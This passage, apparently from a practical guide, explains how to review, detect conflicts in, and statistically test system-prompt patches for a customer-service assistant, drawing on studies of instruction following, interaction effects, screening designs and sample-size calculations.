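Review can also prolong harm. Suppose the assistant's cleaning advice ruins ten pans a day, and a prompt patch would correct it. Suppose also that one unreviewed patch in twenty causes a new fault that ruins 200 pans before anyone finds it, and that review catches half of these faults. Reviewing a patch then saves an average of five pans (200 × 1/20 × 1/2), so review does more good than harm only if it takes less than half a day. The old advice would ruin less than one pan during a two-hour review, but 20 during a two-day review.

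The shop can often avoid this trade-off by switching off the faulty advice while it reviews the patch. Customers can ask staff in the meantime, and nobody loses a pan by following the faulty advice. This wouldn't work if the fault affected everything the assistant did and the shop had too few staff to take over from the assistant.

FedRAMP's *RFC-0007 Significant Change Notification Standard*, a draft rule, also proposed letting providers make most changes without asking permission first, but it would require them to consult the agencies that use the service before major changes in functionality. For code repositories that hold model weights and security software, Anthropic added extra human reviews for some changes but used Claude to help review routine ones, especially in less sensitive files. For prompt patches, a model could compare versions and run the standard tests in minutes, and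 the approver would then judge the results.

Slow review may also lead employees to make fixes without telling anyone. The employee who made the February change to Grok reportedly wanted to help and didn't ask anyone first, though xAI didn't say whether a slow process was part of the reason. The shop can watch for this by tracking three figures each month: the median time to approval, the share of changes that use the emergency path, and the number of live changes without a register entry. If all three rise together, the manager should make the ordinary review faster before sending another reminder to use it.

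## Reading the instructions for conflicts

A reviewer who reads the kitchen shop's whole prompt may notice that the refund patch and the approval patch contradict each other, but such conflicts get harder to spot as the prompt grows. Ten instructions make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, and hardly any reviewer will compare them all. Arbiter, a method Mason used on the prompts of three coding assistants, breaks the comparison into steps that software can partly take over. It needs only the text of the prompt, so a team can use it before a change goes live.

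### Comparing labelled blocks

To apply Arbiter's rules to version 2.1.50 of Claude Code's prompt, Mason first split the text into 56 continuous blocks and labeled them by hand. The most important labels show which topics or tools a block covers and whether it commands, forbids, advises or just informs.

Software then selects the pairs worth comparing. The 56 blocks make 1,540 pairs, so applying five rules to each would take 7,700 checks. (Mason's figure of 15,680 counts every pair twice and compares each block with itself.) Most pairs have no topic in common, or have labels that can't produce the conflict a rule looks for. Dropping them leaves 100 to 200 relevant pairs. The filter depends on accurate labels. If somebody gave the shop's refund patch the topic "damaged goods" and the approval patch the topic "staff", the filter would wrongly drop the pair.

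The rules check for contradictions, overlaps, word-for-word duplicates, unclear priority and hidden dependencies between distant parts of the prompt. Ordinary code finds the duplicates and priority problems, a language model identifies overlaps and dependencies, and the contradiction rule uses both code and a model. The analysis of Claude Code's prompt produced 21 patterns.

| Pattern | Number | Example |
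|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 4 | "Always use" and "never use" the same tool |
| Overlap | 13 | A rule against creating new files appears in the section on tone and again in the descriptions of two tools |
| Unclear priority | 2 | One section encourages several tool calls at once, while the instructions for saving code set a fixed order |
| Hidden dependency | 2 | Plan mode restricts the file-editing tools, and a general rule forbids editing files through the command line, so the model may have no permitted way to change a file |

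Repeated rules do no harm while they agree, but they can drift apart when somebody edits one copy and doesn't know about the others.

### One contradiction step by step

Claude Code has a tool called TodoWrite, which keeps a list of the steps in a task. The general instructions tell the model to "ALWAYS use" it. The instructions for making a commit tell it to "NEVER use TodoWrite". Arbiter's steps find the conflict like this:

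1. Both blocks get the topic TodoWrite. One gets the label "command" and the other "prohibition".
2. Because the blocks share a topic and have opposite labels, the filter keeps the pair for the contradiction rule.
3. Somebody, or a language model, decides whether both instructions can apply to one request. They can, because a user may ask the assistant to fix a fault and commit the result.
4. The team narrows the general instruction so that it no longer covers commits, which is the repair Mason suggests.

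The command appears in two blocks and the ban in two others, one on commits and one on pull requests. Each command block contradicts each ban block, which gives the four contradictions in the table. All four come from a single conflict about one tool, but a team that corrected only one copy of the command would leave two of them in place. After the repair, a program that compares only labels would still flag the same pairs, because the command and the ban are both still there. The reviewer should add the exception to the topic label or mark the pairs as resolved.

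Mason judges that static checks could detect 20 of the 21 patterns, meaning that a program could find them by comparing labels, without running the assistant or calling a language model. Nobody has measured this. The same person labelled the blocks and decided what counted as a pattern, with no second labeller, so there is no figure for how many conflicts Arbiter misses or how many false alarms it raises. It is also unclear which pattern is the exception, because the paper's main text names the gap in plan mode, but its appendix marks the clash between the rule to be concise and the frequent use of TodoWrite.

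Simpler tools tend to flag problems of style. *Configuration, Not Conscience* ran PromptLint, a program with fixed rules, on 407 system prompts. Its most common warnings were for over-long sentences (95% of prompts), vague quantities (87%) and inconsistent terms (81%). A warning that applies to nearly every prompt doesn't help anyone decide what to fix first. But inconsistent terms matter for conflict checks, because a program that matches topics by their words won't connect a line about "refunds" with one about "money back".

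Privacy policies have similar problems, and researchers have checked far more of them. *Privacy Washing* (2026) describes an earlier program, PolicyLint, that found contradictions in 14.2% of 11,430 policies for Android apps. It also cites a 2008 classification that separates surface contradictions, such as negations and mismatched numbers, from those that take deeper understanding. "Reply in under 100 words" and "Write at least 150 words" are easy for a program to catch. The shop's refund lines are harder to catch, because a program has to recognize that offering a refund amounts to promising one.

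### Several models reading without rules

Rules catch only the kinds of problem they were written for, so in Arbiter's second phase a language model reads the whole prompt and notes whatever it finds interesting. It also lists what it didn't examine and votes on whether another reader would find more. The next pass uses a different model, which is given all the earlier notes and told not to repeat them. Mason's ten passes on Claude Code's prompt produced 116 findings, two on Codex's produced 15, and three on Gemini CLI's produced 21, for a total of 152.

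Some of these would have been hard to find by comparing pairs of rules. Gemini CLI lets users save preferences, and it also summarizes long conversations to save space. The required format for the summary has no field for saved preferences, so Mason concludes that they must disappear. Each part works as designed, and the fault is in how they interact. Mason treats a bug report from Google as independent confirmation, but that report was about the summarizing step getting stuck in a loop, so it doesn't show that any preference was lost.

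In October 2026, after an outside review, Mason corrected three statements about this phase. The first version of the paper said that each series of passes ended only when three models in a row had voted to stop, but the Codex and Gemini series ended at the first vote to stop. The difference could matter a lot, because on Claude Code's prompt the last two models found another 22 problems after the first vote.

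The first version also listed human review and agreement between models as protection against invented findings. But Mason had read the findings without recording whether each one was correct, and the models could hardly confirm one another's findings because they had been told not to repeat them. The error rate for the 152 findings is therefore unknown. Mason now treats the claim that different models notice different kinds of problem as a hypothesis, because one model reading ten times under the same instruction might have produced the same variety.

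The models also rated the severity of their own findings. They rated 14 as "alarming", which on Arbiter's scale means certain to cause failures. However, Mason analysed only the text and didn't test whether any finding changes what an assistant does.

The billed API costs for all three prompts came to $0.27, excluding one pass that ran on a subscription. Checking the results is the larger burden. At ten minutes each, 152 findings would take about 25 hours. The shop's prompt is much shorter and should produce fewer findings. If its manager wants some confirmation, she can have two models read the prompt without seeing each other's notes and start with the problems that both report. Both models may still miss some of the same problems.

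### Which of two conflicting instructions a model follows

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested how models respond to contradictory instructions. They used 1,080 small tasks with instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as writing the same field name in different styles of capitalization. They kept the wording fixed and varied each instruction's position, the kind of message it appeared in, and its label. They tested 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download, most of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 26 set-ups. They scored the 1,887,356 replies with ordinary code. Unless stated otherwise, the percentages below cover only replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions.

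The models followed the first of two conflicting lines in 72% to 95% of replies, depending on the set-up, when both lines were in the same message, and in 23% to 63% when the lines were in separate messages. When both lines were in the system message, the models followed the second 11% to 36% of the time.

This is a problem for people who patch prompts by adding corrections below the original instructions. In the shop's prompt, the approval patch comes forty lines after the refund patch it was meant to correct. A person would probably read the later line as the correction, but on this evidence the model would more often follow the earlier one and offer the refund. Most of the test instructions were single lines in short prompts, so the effect may be weaker across forty lines of other text.

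The kind of message mattered too, but its effect depended on the model family. Laddha and colleagues put an operator's instruction first, in the system message, and a conflicting one later, in a user message, a tool result or a saved note. Alibaba's Qwen 3 models followed the operator's instruction 6% to 17% of the time, and its Qwen 3.5 models did so 12% to 42% of the time. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank operators above users, followed it 63% and 76% of the time. Including replies in which the model took no action lowers those two figures to 35% and 51%.

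In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the operator's instruction was less effective in the system message than in a user message that labelled it as the operator's policy. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points across all 26 set-ups. The models' message formats also put the tool definitions in the system message, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the message type from the effect of placing the instruction near those definitions. The gap didn't appear in formatting tasks, which offered no such tools.

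Other studies suggest that wording can matter more than the type of message. According to Laddha and colleagues, *Control Illusion* found that a phrase like "CEO requires" in a user's message influenced models more than the system role did. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes a test that gives a model credit only if it solves every close variant of a task, including paraphrases. GPT-5, the most robust model in that test, scored 18.3% lower than on the ordinary version.

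An operator can also state priorities explicitly. Laddha and colleagues numbered instructions and told the models to follow the one with the lowest number when instructions conflicted. The largest Qwen 3.5 model did so in 76% of replies without reasoning and 95% with it. But when the count included replies that followed neither instruction, no model reliably kept even two priority levels in order 95% of the time.

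Staff who read transcripts will rarely see any sign of a contradiction. In every set-up, a search for typical phrases found that at most 2.9% of replies to a conflicting pair mentioned the conflict or hedged.

### Where the studies disagree

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) found that contradicting an instruction made no detectable difference to how often a coding assistant followed it. The experiment covered 1,650 Claude Code sessions. An instruction file told the assistant to begin every function it wrote with a short marker comment, and in some sessions a second file forbade comments inside functions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the marker to 63.7% of functions without the ban and 64.1% with it. It never added the marker when there was no instruction file.

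One possible explanation is that the two instructions weren't equally strong. The marker rule was exact and came with a reason, an internal code audit, while the ban was a general preference for clean code. The model may have treated the exact rule as an exception to the general one. McMillan didn't test this explanation and tried only one very simple instruction. In the experiments by Laddha and colleagues, the competing instructions differed only in the option they specified, so their order could have more influence on the outcome.

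Results on position also conflict. McMillan moved the marker rule from the top of a 250-line file to the bottom and found no reliable change, although the study could have missed an effect smaller than about six percentage points. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that Claude and Gemini models were more likely to follow items late in a list. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) found no consistent pattern across models. These three studies don't refute the advantage of the first line, because they measured whether a model follows a given instruction at different places in the text, not which of two incompatible lines it follows.

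When two similar lines in one prompt conflict, their order is the best predictor so far of which one a model will follow, and models tend to follow the earlier one. When the lines are in different messages, the result depends on the model. There is less evidence on the effect of wording. Neumann and colleagues also found that the wider literature is divided on whether system-level instructions settle conflicts as intended. The shop shouldn't rely on any of these effects, since a new model could reverse them. It can replace both refund lines with one: "If an item arrived damaged, say that staff will decide on a refund, and promise nothing before they do."

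### How many instructions a model can follow

Instructions can also fail without contradicting each other, simply because there are too many. Four studies measured this with rules that a program can check:

- Elder and colleagues combined rules on format, length and wording, and excluded outright contradictions.
- Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked for a short essay under up to 160 rules, most of which required or banned particular words. This preprint has not had peer review.
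- *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) rescored 5,993 business reports from IFScale, a test in which models must include up to 500 given words.
- Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini lists of words to replace in a meaningless text.

| Study | Models | Instructions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elder and colleagues | Five open models | 2, then 10 | Instructions followed: 56–88%, then 39–66% |
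| Eliav | Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Qwen models | 10, then 40, then 80 | Replies that followed every rule: 59–94%, then 9–31%, then 0–2% |
| *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* | 24 model configurations | 10, then 500 | Instructions followed: 92–100%, then 7–69% |
| Kutomanov | GPT-4o mini | 37 to 38 | 95% of replacements correct |

Eliav's figures look the worst because a reply that breaks even one rule counts as a failure. With ten rules, Claude Sonnet 5 produced a perfect reply 93.8% of the time, which corresponds to following each rule about 99.4% of the time if failures are independent. At that rate, about 60% of its replies would still be perfect with 80 rules. None of the 160 replies with 80 rules were perfect, so the model must also have become worse at following individual rules.

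An essay of fixed length gets harder to write as the list of required and banned words grows, so worse results with a longer list don't prove that the model lost track of the instructions. Kutomanov argues that most studies can't separate the effect of the number of instructions from the effect of the task's difficulty.

The scoring method can also hide the decline. In a study that Kutomanov summarizes, 65.7% of replies passed on all ten of their instructions when a language model judged them, compared with 21.3% when a program checked the same rules.

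Two studies found evidence against this. McMillan varied the length of the instruction file from 25 to 500 lines, and compliance with the marker rule stayed between 60% and 68% with no clear trend. Laddha and colleagues saw no consistent effect when they varied the number of instructions from 2 to 12, though they used only ten sets.

Part of the difference may come from how many instructions apply at once. In the four studies in the table, nearly every rule applied to every reply, whereas most of the added lines in McMillan's files had nothing to do with the marker. A customer-service prompt is probably somewhere in between, because a line about copper pans doesn't affect the answer to a question about delivery, but rules on tone, length and privacy apply to every reply. The shop should therefore count the lines that can apply to one reply, as well as the total in the file.

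Evidence from real applications is less precise but also discouraging. *AGENTIF* (2025) tested models on instructions from working agent products. Performance generally fell as instructions got longer or contained more constraints, and when instructions exceeded 6,000 words, almost no reply met every constraint. According to Kutomanov, the best model in that study fully satisfied fewer than 30% of the instructions.

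### Instructions that are hard to follow together

Some instructions are compatible but hard to follow together. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) asked models to write code under several style rules. When the only rule was a limit on characters per line, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 followed it 97% of the time. When five other rules were added, the rates fell to 20% for Gemini and 2% for Claude, even though a reader checking all six rules might well have found no contradictions.

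Elder and colleagues call such a pair a soft conflict and propose a way to find one before it reaches customers. A model answers a request several times with only two of the instructions in place, and a program counts the replies that break at least one of the two. The conflict score of a set of instructions is the sum of these counts over all pairs, divided by the number of instructions. Unlike reading the text, this method requires calls to a model, but it doesn't require the finished assistant.

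The average score rose from 0.24 for sets of two instructions to 2.03 for sets of ten. The researchers take this as a sign that conflict helps explain why compliance falls, but the formula alone would produce nearly the same rise. It counts each pair in both directions, which gives one pair per instruction in a set of two and nine in a set of ten. Dividing 2.03 by nine gives about 0.23, so the average pair was no harder to satisfy in the larger sets.

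Comparing sets of the same size gives better evidence. Among sets of ten instructions, those with higher scores had lower compliance, with a correlation of −0.37, so the score accounts for about 14% of the variation in compliance. An instruction that the model often breaks even on its own would also raise the score of every pair it belongs to, so the shop should first test each instruction by itself.

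Testing a single new patch is manageable. If the shop's prompt has 40 instructions, the manager needs to test the new line with each of them. At five replies per pair, that takes 200 calls to the model, compared with 3,900 for testing all the existing pairs. Neither test would catch a conflict that appears only when three instructions are combined. Elder and colleagues give the example of separate limits on the number of words, the number of sentences and the length of each sentence, where any two are easier to meet than all three.

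## Testing patches in combination

Reading a prompt can show that two instructions might clash, but someone has to run the assistant to find out how much worse its replies get. The kitchen shop tests each patch when somebody adds it, by comparing replies with and without the new line. Forty patches could each pass this test and still make the replies poor when combined. For example, the test may be too small to detect a loss of half a point, but forty such losses add up to 20 points. The test also uses the prompt as it was that day, which may have had three patches instead of forty.

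Patches can also change one another's effects. *Promptware Engineering* (2025) uses the distinction between unit tests, which check one prompt alone, and integration tests, which check several together, and warns that unit tests can miss errors that appear only when prompts interact.

### Measuring an interaction

Suppose the shop adds two patches. One limits replies to 80 words, and the other tells the assistant to quote the relevant part of the returns policy. The manager runs the same test conversations with neither patch, with each alone and with both, and records the percentage in which the customer gets a correct and complete answer.

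| | No quotation patch | Quotation patch |
|---|---|---|
| No word limit | 80 | 79 |
| Word limit | 79 | 74 |

An *interaction* is the part of the joint effect of two patches that is not the sum of their separate effects. If Y is the score, the interaction of patches A and B is

Y(AB) − Y(A) − Y(B) + Y(neither) = 74 − 79 − 79 + 80 = −4.

Each patch alone lowers the score by one point, so both together would score 78 if the effects added up. The actual score is 74, perhaps because the quotation uses up words that the answer needed. Adding the word limit lowers the score by one point without the quotation patch and by five points with it. Someone who approved the limit first would have measured a one-point loss, and that figure would have become wrong when a colleague added the quotation patch.

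*CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a study of a recommendation system, uses the same formula and notes that the result depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose two other patches each halve the score, from 80 to 40, and together reduce it to 20. The assistant now fails four customers in five, yet the formula gives 20 − 40 − 40 + 80 = +20, which looks like good news. The manager should therefore always read the interaction alongside the four scores.

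Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, measured how far the effect of combined instructions differs from the sum of their separate effects. They varied the output format (free text, JSON or XML), the persona (none, a generic developer or an expert) and the urgency (none, moderate or extreme). They ran all 27 combinations on 164 programming problems with five OpenAI models and checked the code with hidden tests.

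With no added instructions, GPT-4o mini solved 121 problems. Asking for JSON raised this to 130. The study's predictions imply that moderate urgency alone raised it to 135 and that the expert persona alone lowered it to 117. If these effects had been additive, the model would have solved 140 problems with all three instructions. It solved 120, 12.2 percentage points below the prediction. Across all eight combinations of format, persona and urgency, the average shortfall was 7.6 points for GPT-4o mini and 4.2 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini scored slightly above their predictions.

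With the combined prompt, the model solved only one problem fewer than with no instructions. Most of the 12.2-point shortfall came from losing the gains that the separate instructions had produced. Some of this could happen even if the instructions don't conflict. If the JSON format and the urgency each help with the same problems, adding their gains counts those problems twice and makes the prediction too high. For one GPT-4o combination, the predicted score was 94.5%, higher than any of the five models achieved with any prompt.

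GPT-4o mini solved ten fewer problems when the prompt combined JSON with the persona and urgency than with JSON alone. Overlapping gains can't explain that drop, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the two prompts were equally good. The study's stronger result (p = 0.004) compares the best single instruction with the worst combination of three, and choosing the extremes after seeing the scores exaggerates the difference.

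The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the problems were all short Python functions, so the size of the effect may not apply to a current customer-service assistant. The difference between the model families is more useful to the shop, because it shows that a set of patches that works well together on one model may not on the next. The manager therefore needs to retest the combination whenever the model changes.

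### Choosing which combinations to run

Suppose the shop can switch 40 patches on and off separately in a test copy of the assistant. That makes 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible combinations, and 780 pairs of patches (40 × 39 / 2). The manager can test only a small selection of the combinations, and the best selection depends on what she wants to know.

| Design | Configurations | What it can find | What it can miss |
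|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one patch at a time | 41 | The effect of deleting each patch from the live prompt | Duplicates, and most interactions |
| Remove each patch and each pair | 821 | Every pairwise interaction in the live prompt | Effects that need three or more patches |
| Pairwise covering array | 9 | Obvious failures caused by some pair of on/off settings | The size of any effect |
| Screening design | 44 | The average effect of each patch, if interactions are small | Which patches interact |
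| Screening design with its mirror image | 88 | The average effect of each patch, separate from pairwise interactions | Which patches interact |
| All combinations | About 1.1 trillion | Every effect and interaction | Nothing, but nobody can run it |

**Removing one component at a time.** An *ablation* removes one component, such as a line of the prompt, and measures what changes. *ODRA* (2026), a system that writes synthetic therapy sessions, had four groups of instructions in its prompts. Its developers removed each group in turn, and their measures of behaviour fell negligibly. The remaining groups may have made up for the missing one, so this doesn't show that the developers could remove all four at once.

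Duplicates, such as the overlapping rules that Mason found or the reportedly repeated goblin line, are the clearest case. Suppose the shop's prompt states its privacy rule twice, and the assistant follows the rule in 90% of conversations with either copy or both, but in only 50% with neither. A manager who tests each copy by removing it alone will see no change and conclude that both are useless. If she then deletes both, compliance will fall from 90% to 50%.

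Starting from an empty prompt and adding one patch at a time has the opposite weakness. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) points out that if two components help only in combination, testing each separately won't show this. Adding either component alone would show no benefit, while removing either from the pair would show that it matters but not that it depends on the other.

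A pairwise covering array is a list of configurations in which every pair of patches appears at least once in each of its four states: both on, both off, and each on without the other. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) gives the exact minimum number of configurations. It is the smallest n for which the number of ways to choose n/2 items (rounded up) from n − 1 is at least the number of patches. Eight configurations can cover up to 35 patches and nine can cover up to 56, so 40 patches need nine.

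Their proof also shows how to build the list. With the on and off settings swapped to suit the shop, it works like this:

1. The first configuration is the live prompt, with all 40 patches on.
2. Each patch is off in five of the other eight configurations, and no two patches have the same five. There are 56 ways to choose five from eight, which is enough for 40 patches.
3. Any two patches are both off at least twice, because five and five make ten and there are only eight configurations.
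4. Since their sets of five differ, each patch is also off at least once while the other is on. The first configuration has both on.

NIST (2019) explains in a tutorial that this suits software because a test usually either passes or fails, so testing each combination once can be enough. It suits a language model less well because the model's replies vary. The shop could run 200 conversations in each of the nine configurations and look for obvious failures, such as empty replies or a tool that the model never calls. Each of the last eight configurations has about 15 patches on and 25 off, so if one fails, the manager will need more runs to find the cause. Covering every combination of three patches takes more configurations, and NIST publishes ready-made tables of arrays.

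**Screening designs.** To estimate how much each patch matters, the manager can use a Plackett-Burman design. According to NIST's handbook of engineering statistics, the number of configurations must be a multiple of four and at least one more than the number of patches, so 40 patches require at least 44 configurations. According to the help page *What is a Plackett-Burman design?*, the statistical software Minitab generates these designs for up to 47 factors, so one of this size is available.

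Each patch is on in 22 of the 44 configurations and off in the other 22, and each of the other patches is on in half of each group. A patch's estimated effect, called its main effect, is the average score with it minus the average score without it. In the word limit example, the limit's effect was −1 without the quotation patch and −5 with it, so its main effect is −3.

This design also catches the duplicated privacy rule. Each copy makes a difference of 40 points when the other is off, which is half the time, and none when the other is on. Each copy therefore has a main effect of 20 points, even though removing just one from the live prompt changes nothing.

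The estimates are reliable only if interactions are small, because each interaction between two patches distorts the estimated effects of all the other patches. In the 12-configuration design that NIST prints, an interaction of −4 would move every other patch's estimate up or down by two-thirds of a point. One such error hardly matters, but 40 patches have 780 possible interactions, and the errors they cause may not cancel out.

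Doubling the design removes these errors. The manager runs another 44 configurations, each the mirror image of one in the first set, with every patch's setting reversed. Reversing both patches in a pair doesn't change whether their settings match, so their interaction distorts the scores of a configuration and its mirror image equally. Any third patch is on in one of the two and off in the other, so the distortion cancels out of that patch's estimated effect. *Powerful Foldover Designs* (Stallrich, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives the algebra.

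The 88 configurations still can't show which of the 780 pairs interact. According to Stallrich and colleagues, the usual next step is to pick the factors with clear main effects and look for interactions that involve them. This shortcut can miss interactions. If one patch raises the score by five points when another is off and lowers it by five when the other is on, its main effect is zero, and the manager might never look at the pair.

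Once the manager has three or four suspect patches, she can test every combination of them while leaving the other patches on. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) did this with three tools of an agent that translates mathematics into a form a computer can check. The researchers switched tool definitions on and off in the system prompt to test seven of the eight combinations. For the eighth, with no tools, they reused the score of a model that answered in one step. The shop should run its own "neither" case, with all the suspects off, on the same software as the other cases, or the formula will count any difference in software as an interaction.

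Four suspect patches, each on or off, make 16 combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators* tested four components with eight of the 16 combinations, chosen so that no pairwise interaction could distort a main effect. The combination predicted to be best from the main effects wasn't among the eight, so the researchers ran it separately. The shop should do the same before it releases a new combination, because a prediction from main effects ignores interactions.

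All these designs assume that the manager can switch each patch on or off independently. If one line refers to another, she should treat the two as a single patch. Many configurations lack some safety instructions, so she should run them on a copy of the system that can't pay refunds or reach customers.

### How many conversations a test needs

A drop of a few points is easy to miss. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line that had passed weeks of internal tests but showed a 3% drop on a broader set.

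Suppose the shop's assistant completes 60% of difficult tasks and the manager wants to detect a fall to 57%. She accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (the power). These choices correspond to the multipliers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula. If each version gets its own random sample of tasks, the number she needs for each is

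(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.57 × 0.43) / 0.03² ≈ 4,230.

She can save most of this work by running both versions on the same tasks. Some tasks are easy and some hard, and with a paired test these differences affect both versions equally. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula, in which the variance of the change in each task replaces the variances of the two separate scores. If 10% of tasks change outcome, with 6.5% getting worse and 3.5% getting better, the number of tasks is

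(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 − 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 860.

The saving depends on how many tasks change outcome. If 20% do, the shop needs about 1,740 tasks. Some will change because the model's replies vary, so the manager should first run the unchanged prompt twice and count the differences. Kotawala compared 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that pairing typically reduced the number of tasks required by a factor of 2.15. Two versions of one prompt may agree more often than two different models, in which case the saving would be larger.

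The manager can analyse the results with McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks whose outcome changed. Suppose that, out of 1,000 tasks, 65 passed before and fail now, while 35 failed before and pass now. The test statistic is (65 − 35)² / (65 + 35) = 9. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so the net fall of 30 passes is unlikely to be due to chance.

Common calculators make it easy to get the sample size wrong. In an example with scores of 65% and 60%, Kotawala shows that three of five popular tools and formulas lead to a sample size of 515 tasks instead of the correct 1,028 if the user applies a common adjustment for pairing to their output. A team that made this mistake would run about half the tasks it needed and might take its failure to find a difference as a good result.

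A paired test on the shop's 500 test conversations can reliably detect a fall of about four percentage points if 10% of outcomes change, so passing doesn't rule out a fall of two points. The register should record both whether the patch passed and the range of changes consistent with the results.

The conversations also have to be different enough to count separately. The manager would learn little about delivery from five hundred variations on one refund question. Kotawala found that 4 of 9 gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of a benchmark were too small to resolve with its 12,032 questions. When the analysis allowed for similarities between questions on the same subject, the number rose to 6.

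Interactions take more data to measure because the formula combines four uncertain scores. If the scores of 80, 79, 79 and 74 are percentages of completed tasks, detecting the interaction of −4 takes about 3,360 independent tasks in each of the four configurations. Measuring all 780 pairs this way would take millions of replies.

A screening design needs less data than removing one patch at a time because every conversation contributes to the estimate for every patch. If the manager runs 100 different conversations in each of the 88 configurations, she has 4,400 with any given patch and 4,400 without it. Those 8,800 conversations are enough to detect a main effect of three points for each of the 40 patches. Removing one patch at a time would take about 35,000 replies, even with paired tasks, at 860 per configuration. However, screening measures a patch's average effect when about half of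 the others are off, so she still has to test removing a patch from the live prompt before deleting it.

### False alarms from many tests

When nothing has changed, forty separate tests at the 5% level produce two false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87% (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). Investigating false alarms wastes time, and a manager who has seen several may start to ignore alarms.

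The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 40 tests must then reach a significance level of 0.125%, and the paired test needs about 1,820 tasks instead of 860. The shop can also keep the 5% level for a first round and repeat only the significant tests on new conversations. A false alarm then has at most a 5% chance of recurring. For safety measures, retesting is usually better than a strict first round, because an unnecessary retest does much less harm than a missed fault.

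Checking the results every day and stopping at the first significant one also increases false alarms. Kotawala applied a method that allows continuous checking, but it roughly doubled the threshold a difference had to reach. A small team will probably find it easier to fix the number of conversations in advance and wait.

### What to measure

A patch can improve one part of the assistant's behaviour and damage another, so the shop needs several measures.

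| Measure | Test conversations | How to score them |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | A random sample of customers' requests | Whether the assistant gave the right answer or took the right action |
| Wrongful refusals | Harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, such as questions about boning knives | The share that the assistant or a filter refused |
| Harmful compliance | Threats, requests for other people's addresses and attempts to get around the rules | The share that got what they asked for |
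| Tone | Complaints, confused customers and ordinary questions | Ratings by staff, or by a model that staff have checked |
| Cost | All of the above | Text processed, tool calls, waiting time and transfers to staff |

Tests for wrongful refusals and harmful compliance need separate sets of conversations, because an assistant could score perfectly on harmful requests by refusing everything, or on harmless ones by refusing nothing. The knife patch, which raised the threshold of the violence filter, would look like a clear success if the shop tested only questions about knives.

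Serious failures are rare, so a test that finds none can be very weak evidence of safety. If 300 attempts to get a home address out of the assistant all fail, the shop could report "no leaks in 300 attempts, so the leak rate is probably below 1%", but it shouldn't claim that leaks can't happen.

An average can also hide a large fall for a small group. Suppose 5% of customers write in Polish, and a patch about English politeness reduces their success rate from 80% to 40%. The overall rate falls by only two percentage points. The manager should break down the results by language, account type and model version, including any model that the assistant switches to when the usual one is busy.

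*CASPER* (2026) automates the related idea of tracking regressions in "slices", groups of similar cases on which a model should do uniformly well or badly. A regression is a behaviour that was acceptable before a change and is worse after it. The paper draws on earlier research into detecting toxic language, which argued that a single failed case is too unreliable to count as a regression and that an overall score is too coarse. The shop could treat "damaged goods, trade account" as one slice and "delivery questions in Polish" as another.

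Comparing 40 patches on five measures in six groups of customers takes 1,200 tests. At the 5% significance level, about 60 of these would be false alarms even if no patch had any effect. The manager should choose in advance the few comparisons that could block a release, and treat the rest as leads to check with new data. Small groups also need extra sampling, because a random sample of 500 conversations would include only about 25 in Polish.

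### Building the regression set

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of regression tests that covers the core tasks and earlier failures. The set runs automatically whenever the model, the prompt templates, the method of ranking search results or a large part of the documents changes. The tests check for new factual errors, weaker refusals, leaks of sensitive information and worse results on measures of bias. They don't require identical text, because a language model would constantly fail such a test. The framework is a proposal, but the shop can easily adopt its main idea by running the tests linked to all 40 patches after every change, so that a new patch can't undo an old fix unnoticed.

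If a test set contains only past incidents, the assistant should do well on it because the patches were written to fix those conversations. It may still be no better at handling unfamiliar complaints. The set also omits wrong answers that customers believed, since those customers would not have opened a ticket.

Conversations that went badly once also tend to go better on a second attempt, even if nobody changes anything. Suppose the assistant mishandles a certain type of question 30% of the time, and the shop collects 50 conversations in which it did. If staff rerun them with the old prompt, about 35 will go well by chance. A team that ran only the new prompt would therefore credit a patch that did nothing with fixing 70% of the failures. The manager should run both versions on every test conversation, several times each.

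The shop therefore also needs a random sample of recent conversations, with personal details removed, and some new ones on subjects close to each patch. For the copper pan instruction, these might include questions about copper saucepans and cleaning copper. The manager should report the results on incidents separately, because only the random sample can estimate how often customers get a bad reply. She should also hide some conversations from the people who write patches, or they may gradually adapt the prompt to the test.

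Customers' questions change, so the manager has to replace part of the sample regularly. Each time she does, she also has to run the old prompt on the new conversations. Otherwise she can't tell whether a lower score is due to a worse assistant or harder questions.

### When a model does the scoring

A program can check whether a reply mentions a price or calls the refund tool, but it can't easily tell whether an apology sounds sincere, so many teams use another language model, called a judge, for such checks. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that ordinary statistical tests on a judge's raw scores produce too many false alarms. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when the judge's agreement with people was "almost perfect", even though teams often cite close agreement to defend using these tests.

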